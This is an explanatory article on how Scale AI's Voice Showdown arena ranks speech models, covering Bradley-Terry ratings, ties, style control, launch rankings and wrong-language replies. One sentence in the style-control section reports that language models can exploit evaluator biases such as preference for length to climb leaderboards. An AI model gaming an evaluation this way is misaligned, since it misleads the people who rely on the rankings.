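Each vote compares two models, but a leaderboard has to put six or eight in order. Simply counting wins would favour any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Scale instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths. Gosai and colleagues write the chance that a user prefers model m₁ to model m₂ as

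P(m₁ ≻ m₂) = σ(β₁ − β₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here β₁ and β₂ are the two models' strengths, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.4 gives the stronger model about a 60% chance, and a lead of 1.1 gives it 75%.

The formula assumes that a given rating lead produces the same expected win rate whichever two models are involved. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A should beat C about 69% of the time, but real votes may not follow that pattern.

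### Fitting the strengths

Nobody can observe a strength directly, so Scale's software searches for the strengths that best match the votes. In Scale AI's report on the text arena, each vote becomes a number h, which is 1 if the user preferred m₁, 0 if they preferred m₂ and 0.5 for a tie. (Gosai and colleagues list the codes in the opposite order. Taken literally, that would put the worst model first, so it is presumably a slip.) The software then compares h with the predicted probability p, using a penalty called cross-entropy:

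ℓ(h, p) = −[h ln p + (1 − h) ln(1 − p)]

The penalty is small when the prediction is close to the vote and large when it is confidently wrong. The best strengths are those that give the lowest average penalty over all battles.

Suppose A and B meet 100 times. A wins 50 battles, B wins 30 and 20 end in ties.

| Predicted chance for A | Penalty when A wins | Penalty when B wins | Penalty for a tie | Average |
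| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.714 | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.780 | 0.696 |

The average is lowest at 60%, which is A's 50 wins plus half of the 20 ties, out of 100 votes. A's strength is therefore higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The fit can reproduce the result exactly when there are only two models, but S2S has six, so five differences in strength have to summarise the results of 15 pairs, and some predictions for particular pairs will be wrong. These errors cancel out over all of a model's battles, so its predicted wins add up to its actual wins, with each tie counted as half a win.

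Scale calls the results Elo ratings, after the chess system, but chess federations update a player's rating after every game, so recent games count for more. Chatbot Arena originally updated its ratings the same way. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues switched to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the order of battles does not affect the ratings. They reasoned that they had the full history of votes and that most models, unlike chess players, do not change.

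They acknowledged that a company can change a model it hosts without telling anyone. When they separated the previously combined votes for two versions of GPT-4, the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152. If a company quietly improved a voice model in Voice Showdown, its old losses would still count against it.

### What a tie is worth

Scale counts both "both" and "neither" votes as 0.5. This matters little for deciding which model is better, since these votes don't favour either model. But someone choosing a voice assistant would also want to know how often both answers were unacceptable. Scale collects the votes needed to calculate this but has not published the figures.

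Counting a tie as half a win also pulls two models' ratings closer together. If A wins 60% of the battles that have a winner, and 35% of all battles are ties, A's score drops to 56.5%. This would be harmless if every pair tied equally often, because all the gaps would shrink similarly.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a tie means that two models are equally good. The researchers studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots, in which 30–40% of battles were ties. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. Leaving ties out of the updates made Bradley-Terry predictions about 1.1% more accurate in relative terms, even though ties were still among the results to be predicted. Leaving out the same number of battles at random did not help.

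Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings. Voice Showdown has many casual prompts, which are often easy and so should produce more ties, but are also subjective, which should produce fewer. The gain in accuracy was small, so Scale's treatment of ties probably didn't distort its rankings badly.

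Other statistical models give ties their own probability. One, proposed in 1967, treats a tie as a difference too small for the judge to notice. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried this and a similar method on Chatbot Arena's votes and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of chatbots cut the errors about a hundredfold. Scale could use that approach, but it needs more votes per pair than a young arena may have.

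### The anchor and the factor of 400

Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change them. To fix the ratings, Scale sets an anchor model, Qwen 3 Omni, to 1000 on both boards. Gosai and colleagues chose it because it is competitive, has open weights, and can reply in both text and speech.

Scores on the two boards are not comparable, even though both use the same anchor. Qwen 3 Omni would score 1000 on both even if it wrote much better than it spoke. A model with 1020 in Dictate and 1060 in S2S has a bigger lead over Qwen in speech, but it may not be better at speech than at text.

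Scale AI's report on the text arena then applies "a scaling factor of 400", without giving the formula. There are two ways to do this. The usual chess convention is

R = 1000 + 400 × (β − β_anchor)/ln 10

The alternative multiplies the difference in strength by 400 without dividing by ln 10 (about 2.3). The models rank in the same order either way, but a given lead in points implies a different expected win rate on each scale.

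| Lead in points | Chance of winning, chess convention (base 10) | Chance of winning, strengths multiplied by 400 (natural log) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 53% | 51% |
| 42 | 56% | 53% |
| 73 | 60% | 55% |
| 140 | 69% | 59% |
| 344 | 88% | 70% |

The top Dictate model leads the anchor by 73 points, which means it would win three in five of their battles under the chess convention, or 11 in 20 under the natural-log version. A regular user might notice the first margin, but few people would notice the second without keeping count.

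Scale's earlier leaderboards followed Chatbot Arena's method, but descriptions of that method differ. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces Chatbot Arena code that uses the chess convention, a scale of 400 and a base of 10. In a later post about extending the Bradley-Terry model, LMArena writes that it normally multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, which describes the natural-log version. LMArena calls this step "purely cosmetic", and it doesn't affect the order or the predictions, but it does change what 73 points means. The work that Scale AI cites for its own conversion uses base 10, so the chess convention seems more likely.

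### Margins of error and shared ranks

A different sample of votes would have produced slightly different ratings. Scale estimates how different by bootstrapping, a method that Scale AI's *Methodology* explains for its earlier leaderboards. The software draws battles at random from the real ones to make a new set of the same size, putting each battle back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then fits the ratings to the new set and repeats the process, for example 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a model's ratings form its confidence interval.

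Most models in Voice Showdown have intervals of 10 to 16 points either side of their rating. Because intervals narrow as battles accumulate, their width is another clue to the conversion. If battles were spread evenly and there were no ties, intervals of this size would require roughly 15,000 battles across the two boards under the chess convention and nearly 80,000 under the natural-log version. Ties would lower both estimates. Gu and colleagues refer to "thousands of blind comparisons", which fits the smaller number better. This calculation is rough, and Scale could settle the question by publishing the formula.

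A model's rank is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, meaning those whose whole interval lies above its own. Models can therefore share a rank, and a model's rank can be better than its position by rating. In the first text ranking, six models had higher ratings than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only three were clearly ahead, so it ranked fourth.

The rule is conservative about separating models. Grok Voice leads Qwen 3 Omni by 24 points in S2S, but they share third place because their intervals overlap by three points. The margin of error on the gap is only about 20 points, so a direct test would probably have put Grok ahead. Chiang and colleagues designed the rule to rarely rank a model too low, accepting that it would rank some too high. Their guarantee relies on intervals wide enough to hold for all models at once, whereas Scale AI describes computing one for each model separately.

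The intervals measure only the random variation from sampling votes. They don't account for an unrepresentative group of voters, and they can be narrow even if the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes poorly. Testing the fit requires comparing the model's predictions with the actual results for pairs.

### A result the ratings don't predict

Scale's technical post allows one such comparison. Gosai and colleagues report that GPT Realtime 1.5 "loses roughly three out of four head-to-head battles" against its predecessor, GPT Realtime. The newer model is 42 points behind on the baseline ratings, which implies a loss rate of 56% under the chess convention or 53% under the natural-log version. A 75% loss rate would need a gap of 191 points under the first or 439 under the second. The gap stays at 42 points after Scale adjusts for style, so differences in length or formatting do not explain the discrepancy.

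Ties might explain part of the gap. If "three out of four" excludes ties and 35% of the pair's battles were ties, counting each tie as half a loss would lower the newer model's loss rate to about 66%. The rate would fall to 56% only if about three-quarters of the battles were ties, a far larger share than Tang and colleagues found in other arenas.

The two models may also have been compared only a few times. If the newer model's true loss rate were 56%, it would still lose at least 75% of 20 battles about one time in fifteen, but at least 75% of 100 battles less than one time in 10,000. Scale's sampling rule favours pairs with few battles, and if battles were spread evenly, this pair would probably have had several hundred. But a battle can only happen when someone is already using one of the two models, and Scale has not published the number of battles for any pair.

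The prompts in these battles could also have been unusual. GPT Realtime 1.5 does worst on short, noisy and non-English prompts. If it lost half its English battles against GPT Realtime and 85% of its non-English ones, it would lose 62% of the time with Voice Showdown's overall mix of languages. For that figure to reach 75%, about seven in ten of the pair's battles would have to be non-English. That could happen if the two models' users differed greatly from everyone else, but Scale has given no sign of this.

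Finally, a single strength for each model may not describe the two models well. Because the fit reproduces each model's total wins, a model that does worse than predicted against one opponent must do better than predicted against others. If every pair met equally often, GPT Realtime 1.5 would have scored about five percentage points better than predicted, on average, against the other four models. Gosai and colleagues write that its answers improve when it hears the user correctly. Better answers might help it more against other companies' models than against its predecessor.

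Similarity could have a more general effect. Ameli and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model to allow correlation between two competitors' performances. If two models usually give almost the same answer, a small but consistent weakness in one can decide most of their battles. But to turn a predicted 56% win rate into 75%, the correlation between the two models' performances would have to be about 0.95, assuming that other pairs had none. That seems too high for models that differ so much in how well they understand speech.

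None of these explanations is convincing alone. A combination of ties and an unusual mix of prompts seems most plausible, although "three out of four" might also refer to a subset of battles that the post does not specify. In every case the older model comes out ahead, so their order is not in doubt. But given the discrepancy, readers should be wary of using the ratings to predict how often one model will beat another. Chiang and colleagues published a grid of win rates for pairs of models in Chatbot Arena. A similar grid for the 15 S2S pairs would show whether this result is an exception.

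A single rating can also hide differences between groups of users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that fitting one Bradley-Terry score to people who want different things can systematically misrepresent some of them. For example, Scale AI reports that one version of DeepSeek R1 ranked sixth on coding prompts in Scale's text arena and 17th on everything else. Its combined rank was also 17th because most prompts weren't about code, so a programmer who looked only at the combined list would have missed a good option.

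### One rating for many voices

In S2S, each model answers in several voices, but Scale credits every vote to the underlying model. If GPT Realtime wins a battle in its Marin voice and loses one in its Coral voice, its rating reflects one win and one loss. Rating the 52 model-voice pairs separately would have left each pair with few battles.

This matters because a model's voices differ in popularity. Gu and colleagues report that one unnamed model wins 30 percentage points more often in its best voice than in its worst. If the model had only these two voices, and won 65% of battles in one and 35% in the other against opponents of average strength, its rating would depend on how often each voice appeared.

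| Share of battles in the better voice | Overall win rate | Rating compared with an average opponent (chess convention) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 35% | −108 |
| 20% | 41% | −63 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 59% | +63 |
| 100% | 65% | +108 |

The two voices are 215 points apart, a wider gap than the 140 points between the best and worst models in S2S. A company could therefore climb the leaderboard by withdrawing an unpopular voice, without improving its model's speech understanding or reasoning. Adding an experimental voice that few people liked would move it down.

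The true spread may be smaller than 30 points, because comparing the best and worst of many voices exaggerates the difference. If a model had ten equally good voices and each took part in 200 battles, chance alone would typically put the highest win rate about 11 percentage points above the lowest. Scale reports neither the number of battles behind its figure nor a margin of error, but chance would explain the whole 30 points only if each voice had very few battles.

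The pooled rating, which Gosai and colleagues describe as a model's "aggregate capability across its full voice catalog", is more precisely an average over the voices Scale's software happened to choose. Because of the voice swap, this average may differ a good deal from what people normally hear. A user who can choose any voice cares more about the best one, and a company building a telephone service will use only one or two.

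LMArena's extension of the Bradley-Terry model could help. It treats a competitor's strength as the sum of several parts, and LMArena has used it to rate AI agents along with the models and tools they use. For Voice Showdown, the parts would be the model and the voice:

P(m₁ with v₁ ≻ m₂ with v₂) = σ(β₁ + α₁ − β₂ − α₂)

Here α₁ and α₂ are the effects of the two voices. Scale could then publish each model's rating in its default voice, or in its best one. But most voices belong to a single company, so Scale cannot tell from votes alone whether a model gives good answers or just has pleasant voices. It would need an extra assumption, for example that the voice effects average zero within each model. The method would still show which voices help and which hurt. Scale already analyses individual voices, but for the companies that make the models.

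### Adjusting for style

Each board has a baseline ranking and a style-controlled one. The baseline already allows for an answer's position and for whether it came from the in-flow model. The style-controlled version adds two more terms, for length and formatting:

P(m₁ ≻ m₂) = σ(β₁ − β₂ + γ_length φ_length + γ_format φ_format)

The φ terms measure how much longer the first answer is than the second, in tokens, and how much more formatting it has, such as headings, lists and bold type. The software estimates the γ coefficients and the strengths together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, γ_length is positive, and the formula attributes part of a wordy model's success to length instead of strength. The adjusted ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and amount of formatting.

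Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied this standard statistical technique to Chatbot Arena's rankings in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). Scale AI's text report describes only the difference in tokens, and Gosai and colleagues do not mention any such scaling for voice. Scaling would matter for speech because spoken answers are often short.

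The formatting coefficient is 0.31 in Dictate and 0.07 in S2S. If two equally strong models gave answers of equal length, the one with a one-unit advantage in formatting would have a 57.7% chance of winning in Dictate and 51.7% in S2S. Scale does not explain how much formatting makes up one unit, so readers can't tell how large a difference in formatting these percentages describe. Comparing the two coefficients also assumes that Scale measured formatting the same way for both boards. A smaller effect in S2S makes sense, because users there see formatting only in the transcripts.

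Gosai and colleagues also report that users prefer longer, more detailed answers on both leaderboards, but they give no coefficient for length. In the text arena, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Spoken answers rarely differ by that much, so these figures can't replace the missing coefficient.

#### Why the S2S scores rise

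Style control raises the score of every S2S model except the anchor, Qwen 3 Omni, by 15 to 69 points. Qwen 3 Omni gives long answers, but its score is fixed at 1000, so the adjustment for wordiness raises the other models' scores instead of lowering its own.

Suppose Qwen and a rival both start at 1000, and length is worth 50 points to Qwen and 10 to the rival. Removing the effect of length would leave them at 950 and 990. Scale then has to move Qwen back to 1000, so it adds 50 to both, and the rival finishes at 1040. The rival appears to have gained 40 points, although removing the effect of length lowered both ratings and lowered Qwen's more.

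Comparing each model's change with the board's average rise of 39 points shows more clearly which models the adjustment favours. Relative to that average, Qwen 3 Omni falls by 39 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio falls by 24, although Gemini's published score rises by 15. In Dictate, some published scores rise and others fall because some models depend more on length and formatting than Qwen does and others depend less.

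#### Is length style or substance?

People sometimes reward length for its own sake. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that preference models, which are trained to imitate human choices, favour longer answers even when they are no better. It also reports that language models can exploit such biases to climb leaderboards. Without an adjustment, a company could raise its rating by making its model talk more.

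This argument is stronger for speech, because listeners can't skim a long answer as they could a text and must sit through it or interrupt. In S2S, users may vote after hearing three seconds of each answer and glancing at the transcripts, so they can reward an answer that looks thorough without hearing all of it. They might find the same model tiring in a real conversation.

But longer answers are often better because they contain more. A recipe for leftover rice is longer if it includes quantities and warns against leaving cooked rice out overnight. Style control would attribute some of the value of that information to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and more accurate. They describe their analysis as observational, meaning that it finds features that tend to accompany winning but cannot establish that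 they cause it.

Gosai and colleagues write that Grok Voice's baseline rank "undersells its actual performance quality". That follows only if users got no value from the extra length of other models' answers. If people wanted more detail than Grok gave them, its short answers were a weakness and the baseline rank was fair. The baseline ranking better reflects which models people preferred as they are. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a developer who plans to instruct every model to keep its answers to a similar length, though a model may do better or worse under that instruction than the formula predicts.

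Scale's adjustment also covers only features of the words, although people in S2S judge the sound as well. LMArena has extended style control in its text arena to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds. The equivalents for speech would include speed, loudness and warmth, but Scale adjusts for none of them. It would have to decide whether to adjust for each one, since a warm tone, for example, may be only superficially appealing or may be exactly what someone wants from a voice assistant.

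An experiment could separate the effect of length from that of content better than a formula could. Scale could have the same model write a short answer and a longer one that added no information, then see which users chose. If they preferred the longer one, that would suggest length alone was increasing its votes. Repeating the test with a longer answer that did add useful information would show how much of the preference was for the information.

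## The launch rankings and the differences between languages

The launch rankings show how the models stood on 18 March 2026, two days before Voice Showdown opened. Gosai and colleagues give each model a baseline rating and a style-controlled rating, both with 95% intervals, but rank the models only by the baseline. The last column in each of the two tables below ranks them by style-controlled rating, using the same rule (one plus the number of models clearly ahead).

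### Dictate

| Rank | Model | Baseline rating | Interval | Style-controlled rating | Interval | Rank after style control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1073 | 1063–1082 | 1044 | 1028–1058 | 1 |
| 1 | Gemini 3 Flash | 1068 | 1058–1080 | 1043 | 1028–1055 | 1 |
| 3 | GPT-4o Audio | 1019 | 1009–1029 | 1015 | 1004–1027 | 3 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 984–1015 | 1000 | 980–1015 | 3 |
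| 5 | Voxtral Small | 925 | 899–949 | 941 | 916–961 | 5 |
| 5 | Gemma 3n | 918 | 900–932 | 943 | 925–962 | 5 |
| 7 | GPT Realtime | 875 | 863–888 | 926 | 915–938 | 5 |
| 8 | Phi-4 Multimodal | 729 | 705–758 | 797 | 770–825 | 8 |

The two Gemini 3 models are effectively tied. Pro leads by five points, which means it would win about 50.7% of their battles under the formula used for chess ratings, and the two intervals almost coincide. Both models are clearly ahead of the other six, with or without style control. But they had few comparable rivals, because GPT-5 and Claude did not accept audio and Gemma 3n is a small model built by Google for phones.

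GPT-4o Audio and Qwen 3 Omni share third place in Scale's table because their intervals overlap by six points. The launch coverage suggests a clearer result. Gosai and colleagues write that GPT-4o Audio "holds a tier of its own", and VentureBeat calls it "a clear third place". Its lead over Qwen is 19 points with a margin of error of about 18, so it is probably the better of the two, but only just. VentureBeat also places Qwen fourth in both modes, which is its position by rating, but under Scale's rule it shares third in both.

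Qwen has an interval even though Scale fixes its rating at 1000. Presumably the software shifts all the resampled ratings by one constant amount instead of resetting Qwen to 1000 in every resample.

Style control narrows the gap between first and last place from 344 points to 247 and moves GPT Realtime up to a tie for fifth. Most of GPT Realtime's 51-point gain comes from controlling for formatting, which suggests that it writes reasonable answers but formats them more plainly than other models do.

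GPT-4o Audio's rating barely changes, but changes are measured relative to the anchor, Qwen, so this means only that the two models benefit about equally from length and formatting. It doesn't support the conclusion by Gosai and colleagues that GPT-4o Audio's ranking is "almost entirely content-driven". Ratings on the Dictate board rise by 13 points on average, and GPT-4o Audio's change is 17 points below that average. By this measure, Voxtral Small's standing depends least on style, since its change is only three points above the average.

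Some figures in the post's text also differ from its table.

| Change under style control | In the text | In the table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25 | −29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −21 | −25 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 2 points, direction not given | −4 |
| GPT Realtime | +55 | +51 |

Scale updates the ratings daily, so the text may describe a different day's data. Three of the four figures differ by exactly four points in the same direction, which would happen if new votes had slightly changed the estimate for Qwen and shifted every score measured against it. The discrepancies are too small to affect the order. The text is more confusing where it puts the Gemini models at "around 1043" without mentioning that this is their style-controlled score.

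Voxtral Small's interval is about two and a half times as wide as GPT-4o Audio's. An interval narrows with the square root of the number of battles, so Voxtral may have had only about a sixth as many battles as GPT-4o Audio. Scale's sampling rule should have evened out these counts, so perhaps Voxtral joined late or few people chose to talk to it.

Scale could settle this by publishing the number of battles, but Gu and colleagues report only "thousands" in total. Scale does publish vote counts for its text arena. On 28 May 2026, the Scale Labs home page listed 55,200 votes for a GPT-5.2 chat model and 5,400 for Claude Opus 4.7.

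### Speech-to-Speech

| Rank | Model | Baseline rating | Interval | Style-controlled rating | Interval | Rank after style control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1060 | 1048–1072 | 1075 | 1060–1089 | 2 |
| 1 | GPT-4o Audio | 1059 | 1044–1071 | 1102 | 1091–1115 | 1 |
| 3 | Grok Voice | 1024 | 1012–1036 | 1093 | 1080–1111 | 1 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 986–1015 | 1000 | 982–1021 | 4 |
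| 5 | GPT Realtime | 962 | 949–972 | 1015 | 1004–1025 | 4 |
| 6 | GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 911–935 | 973 | 958–984 | 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio leads the baseline ranking by one point, which is too small a gap to be meaningful. Style control moves GPT-4o Audio into first place by raising its score to 1102. Grok Voice rises to 1093, and the two models' intervals overlap by 20 points. Gosai and colleagues call Grok "a close #2", but under Scale's own ranking rule it would share first place.

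With style control, GPT-4o Audio leads Gemini by 27 points, with a margin of error of about 18. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though Gemini's interval ends at 1089, only two points below the start of GPT-4o Audio's. Gemini's interval overlaps with Grok's, so their order is uncertain.

The choice between baseline and style-controlled ratings matters more. In the baseline ratings, Gemini shares the lead with GPT-4o Audio, and Grok is clearly behind. After style control, Grok shares the lead. GPT-4o Audio is in the top group either way, so it is the safest choice for best speech-to-speech model at launch. But its advantage is small. With a 27-point lead over Gemini, it would be expected to win about 54% of their battles.

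OpenAI's three models rank in reverse order of release. GPT-4o Audio, the oldest, is 97 points ahead of GPT Realtime and 139 ahead of GPT Realtime 1.5, the newest. The order is the same with style control. Gosai and colleagues note that GPT Realtime 1.5 does well on Audio MultiChallenge, Scale's test of longer spoken dialogues, and at calling software functions. They attribute its low rank mainly to trouble understanding speech.

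GPT-4o Audio, Qwen 3 Omni and GPT Realtime competed in both Dictate and S2S and finished in the same order in each. GPT Realtime trails Qwen by 125 points in Dictate but only 38 in S2S. GPT Realtime may be relatively better at speaking than at writing, or Qwen may be relatively worse at speaking, since users mostly faulted Qwen for how it sounded.

### Which model leads in which language

Gosai and colleagues report that the Gemini 3 models lead in all languages in Dictate. Gu and colleagues add that these models' advantage grows on non-English prompts.

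The S2S results vary more. GPT-4o Audio leads in most languages other than English, and Gu and colleagues name some of the leaders.

| Language | S2S result |
| --- | --- |
| Arabic | GPT-4o Audio leads |
| Turkish | GPT-4o Audio leads |
| French | Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio is strongest |
| Japanese | Grok Voice is "competitive"; no leader named |
| Portuguese | Grok Voice is "competitive"; no leader named |

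"Competitive" presumably means that Grok ranked near the top but not first. Neither launch post names a leader for Spanish or Hindi, although those are among the main languages in the battles.

GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio are tied overall. If GPT-4o Audio does better in most languages other than English, Gemini may well do slightly better in English, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of battles. Scale has not published a separate English ranking that would show whether it does.

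Scale reports these results without scores, confidence intervals or battle counts, and the counts are probably small. Suppose Turkish accounted for 300 S2S battles, which may be too high, since it isn't among the six languages that Scale singles out as common. Each of the six models would take part in about 100 battles, and its win rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. GPT-4o Audio's lead over Grok on the whole board amounts to a win-rate advantage of only five points. With 300 battles, the top three could easily finish in the wrong order. The wide gap between the best and worst models would be easier to detect.

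Scale also seems to compare languages by win rate, which, unlike a Bradley-Terry rating, doesn't adjust for the strength of a model's opponents. If many Turkish speakers happened to be using GPT Realtime 1.5 when their battles started, all its opponents would look better in Turkish.

GPT Realtime 1.5 is the lowest-rated model on the board, and its rating implies a win rate of about 36% against the other five overall. It would therefore be expected to win less than half the time in any language, including English. Gosai and colleagues report that it does so in every non-English language, but Scale would have to publish the English win rate as well to show that the model is particularly weak in other languages.

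The overall ratings also depend on the mix of languages. A model that won 52% of its English battles and 60% of the others would win about 55% overall with Voice Showdown's mix. With a user base that was 80% non-English, the same model would win more than 58%.

### Answers in the wrong language

Scale has stronger evidence of differences between languages in how often the S2S models answered non-English prompts in English.

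| Model | Non-English prompts answered in English |
| --- | --- |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | about 20% |
| GPT Realtime | about 10% |
| GPT-4o Audio | about 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | about 7% |
| Grok Voice | described as the most stable; no figure |
| Qwen 3 Omni | no figure |

These rates come from the technical post by Gosai and colleagues, and VentureBeat reports the same ones. The shorter launch post by Gu and colleagues gives a rate of roughly 20% for "GPT Realtime models" in general, which makes the older model look twice as unreliable as it was. The technical post's figures are better because they separate the two versions.

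Mismatches were frequent even in Hindi, Spanish, Arabic and Turkish, which are widely spoken and which the models officially support. One user asked in Portuguese to practise Portuguese and complained that the model answered in English.

Some mismatches may be harmless. A Spanish speaker who asks how to say something in English should hear some English in the reply, and many bilingual people don't mind which language they get. Scale does not explain how it identified mismatches or whether it excluded such cases. Harmless mismatches could account for part of the 7% mismatch rate that two quite different models share. They are unlikely to explain why GPT Realtime 1.5's rate is almost three times as high, unless its users made far more requests of this kind.

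Models also make the opposite mistake and answer English prompts in another language. Sometimes the user switches to English partway through a conversation and the model continues in the earlier language. Other times the model mishears the prompt and produces something unrelated in the wrong language. Scale doesn't report how often these failures happen.

Replying in English to speakers of other languages explains only part of GPT Realtime 1.5's low rank. The model did this about ten percentage points more often than its predecessor in the 35% of battles that were not in English, which adds up to 3.5% of all its battles. If it lost every one of these and would otherwise have won half, its overall win rate would fall by just under two percentage points. Under the chess rating convention, the 42-point gap between the two models corresponds to a difference of about six percentage points. The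 rest must come from mismatches in the other direction and from other failures, including answers in the right language to a question the user didn't ask.

### Why short prompts and spoken answers are worse

Mismatches were most common among the shortest quarter of prompts, those under about eight seconds. Scale requires at least five seconds, so these prompts lasted roughly five to eight seconds, or 12 to 20 words at an ordinary pace. Gosai and colleagues offer two reasons: a short recording gives the model less sound from which to identify the language, and recording conditions such as background noise vary more.

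Both are plausible, and borrowed words probably add to the difficulty. A Hindi speaker who asks about a "mobile phone" and a "doctor's appointment" uses several English words, which make up a larger share of a ten-word question than of a fifty-word one.

Difficulty processing the audio cannot fully explain the wrong-language answers, though. GPT-4o Audio, GPT Realtime and Qwen 3 Omni take in audio directly on both boards, yet they answered in the wrong language far less often in Dictate than in S2S. If a model simply mistook Turkish for English, it should answer in English about as often in writing as in speech. Prompt length doesn't explain the difference either, since the median was 11 seconds on both boards.

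Gosai and colleagues conclude that the models had too little multilingual material in their S2S post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. A model might have learned to answer Turkish speech with Turkish text but have had much less practice answering it with Turkish speech. This would explain why the same model does better in writing. It would also explain how a widely spoken language such as Spanish could be difficult for the models, because a company can have vast amounts of Spanish text but few Spanish voice conversations.

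But Scale did not examine the companies' training data, so this explanation is a guess. The summary at the top of the same post instead emphasizes "upstream understanding errors" as the cause of GPT Realtime 1.5's mismatches. Both explanations may be partly right. When a model has low confidence in its interpretation of the speech, it may default to the language it generates with the most confidence, which is probably English for most of these models.

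Other differences between the two modes could matter. People may dictate from quieter places than they talk from, or switch languages less often when they expect a written answer. ChatLab may give the models different instructions in each mode, or represent the earlier conversation differently. When a user has switched languages, a model's instructions, as well as its training, affect whether it follows the language of the latest message or of the conversation as a whole. Gosai and colleagues write that mismatches were "far less" common in Dictate but don't give the rates.

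OpenAI's newer realtime model replied in English at twice the rate of the older one, so something OpenAI changed probably made the problem worse. This gives the training explanation some support, but the change may not have been to the range of languages in the training data. OpenAI might, for example, have trained the newer model more heavily on tasks that happened to be in English.

A controlled test could separate these possibilities. Scale could give a model the same recordings and instructions, with no earlier conversation, and ask for text one time and speech the next. If the gap remained, the users and the app would not be the cause. Scale could then repeat the test while telling the model which language to use. If the mismatches disappeared, the model could speak the language and the problem was only in selecting it. If the model still replied in English, too little training on speech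 in that language would become a much more likely cause. Because Qwen 3 Omni's weights are open, outside researchers could also train it on more multilingual speech to see whether that helped.

### The rankings since March

Gosai and colleagues promised daily updates, and Gu and colleagues pointed readers to a live leaderboard on Scale's website. But as of early December 2026, no later voice table is available in a readable form, so it is unclear which models Scale has added or removed since March, or which ones lead now.

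Scale's other pages suggest that Showdown has become less prominent. The Scale Labs home page of 28 May showed the top five models in the text arena but no voice standings. In early September, Scale Labs listed the same five text models, with ratings within two points of their May values. Some votes had evidently come in, but no newer model had reached the top five.

On 22 October, Scale Labs' leaderboard overview listed neither Showdown arena, but that alone means little because Showdown had its own entry in the site's menu. By 5 November, the menu on the Scale Labs blog no longer included that entry. The blog's index of 28 posts included neither the Voice Showdown launch post nor anything later about the voice arena or the planned full-duplex mode. None of the listed posts announced a closure, so Scale may have stopped the project, moved it or kept it running with little publicity.

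The companies have since replaced several of the models. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 on 7 May, seven weeks after the launch, as the company's first voice model with GPT-5-level reasoning. Grok Voice 3.0 was out by mid-October, as Riley reported in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (2026). Scale had added GPT-Realtime-2 to Audio MultiChallenge by 22 October, according to Scale Labs, but no published voice ranking from Showdown includes it. The launch results are therefore partly out of date for anyone choosing a voice model now, and the high rate of English replies may not apply to OpenAI's newer model.

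## Why models lost

In a follow-up question after an S2S vote, users can select one or more of three reasons for disliking the losing answer: "Model misheard what I said", "Model response was insufficient" and "Model sounded worse". Scale labels these understanding, content quality and speech generation, and keeps them out of the ratings, which reflect only which answers users preferred. Dictate users can't select reasons, so Scale's figures on reasons cover only S2S.

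Scale's two launch posts describe the question differently. Gosai and colleagues write that users say why they disliked the losing response, whereas Gu and colleagues write that users tag why they preferred one response. Someone might choose a response for its warm voice without finding fault with the other. The wording of the checkboxes fits the first description better, but "sounded worse" is still a comparison, so a model with an ordinary voice will get that tick more often if its opponents have excellent voices.

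Users have no box to tick for an answer that was too long, untrue or in the wrong language. A user who spoke Turkish and got a reply in English could reasonably tick any of the three existing boxes. A tie has no loser, so "neither" votes presumably come with no reasons.

### Each model's main weakness

Problems with understanding accounted for 51% of GPT Realtime 1.5's failures. Users mostly faulted Qwen 3 Omni and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio for how they sounded. Grok Voice's failures were spread evenly across the three reasons.

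Mishearing a single word can make an otherwise good response useless. One user mentioned having an interview that day with "Quest Management", and the model responded with information about "Risk Management".

Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, counts every word equally, so it can understate the importance of such a word. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes two speech recognisers that both got about 10% of words wrong on the same 300 workplace recordings. One preserved 87% of the critical details, such as phone numbers and file paths, and the other preserved 79%.

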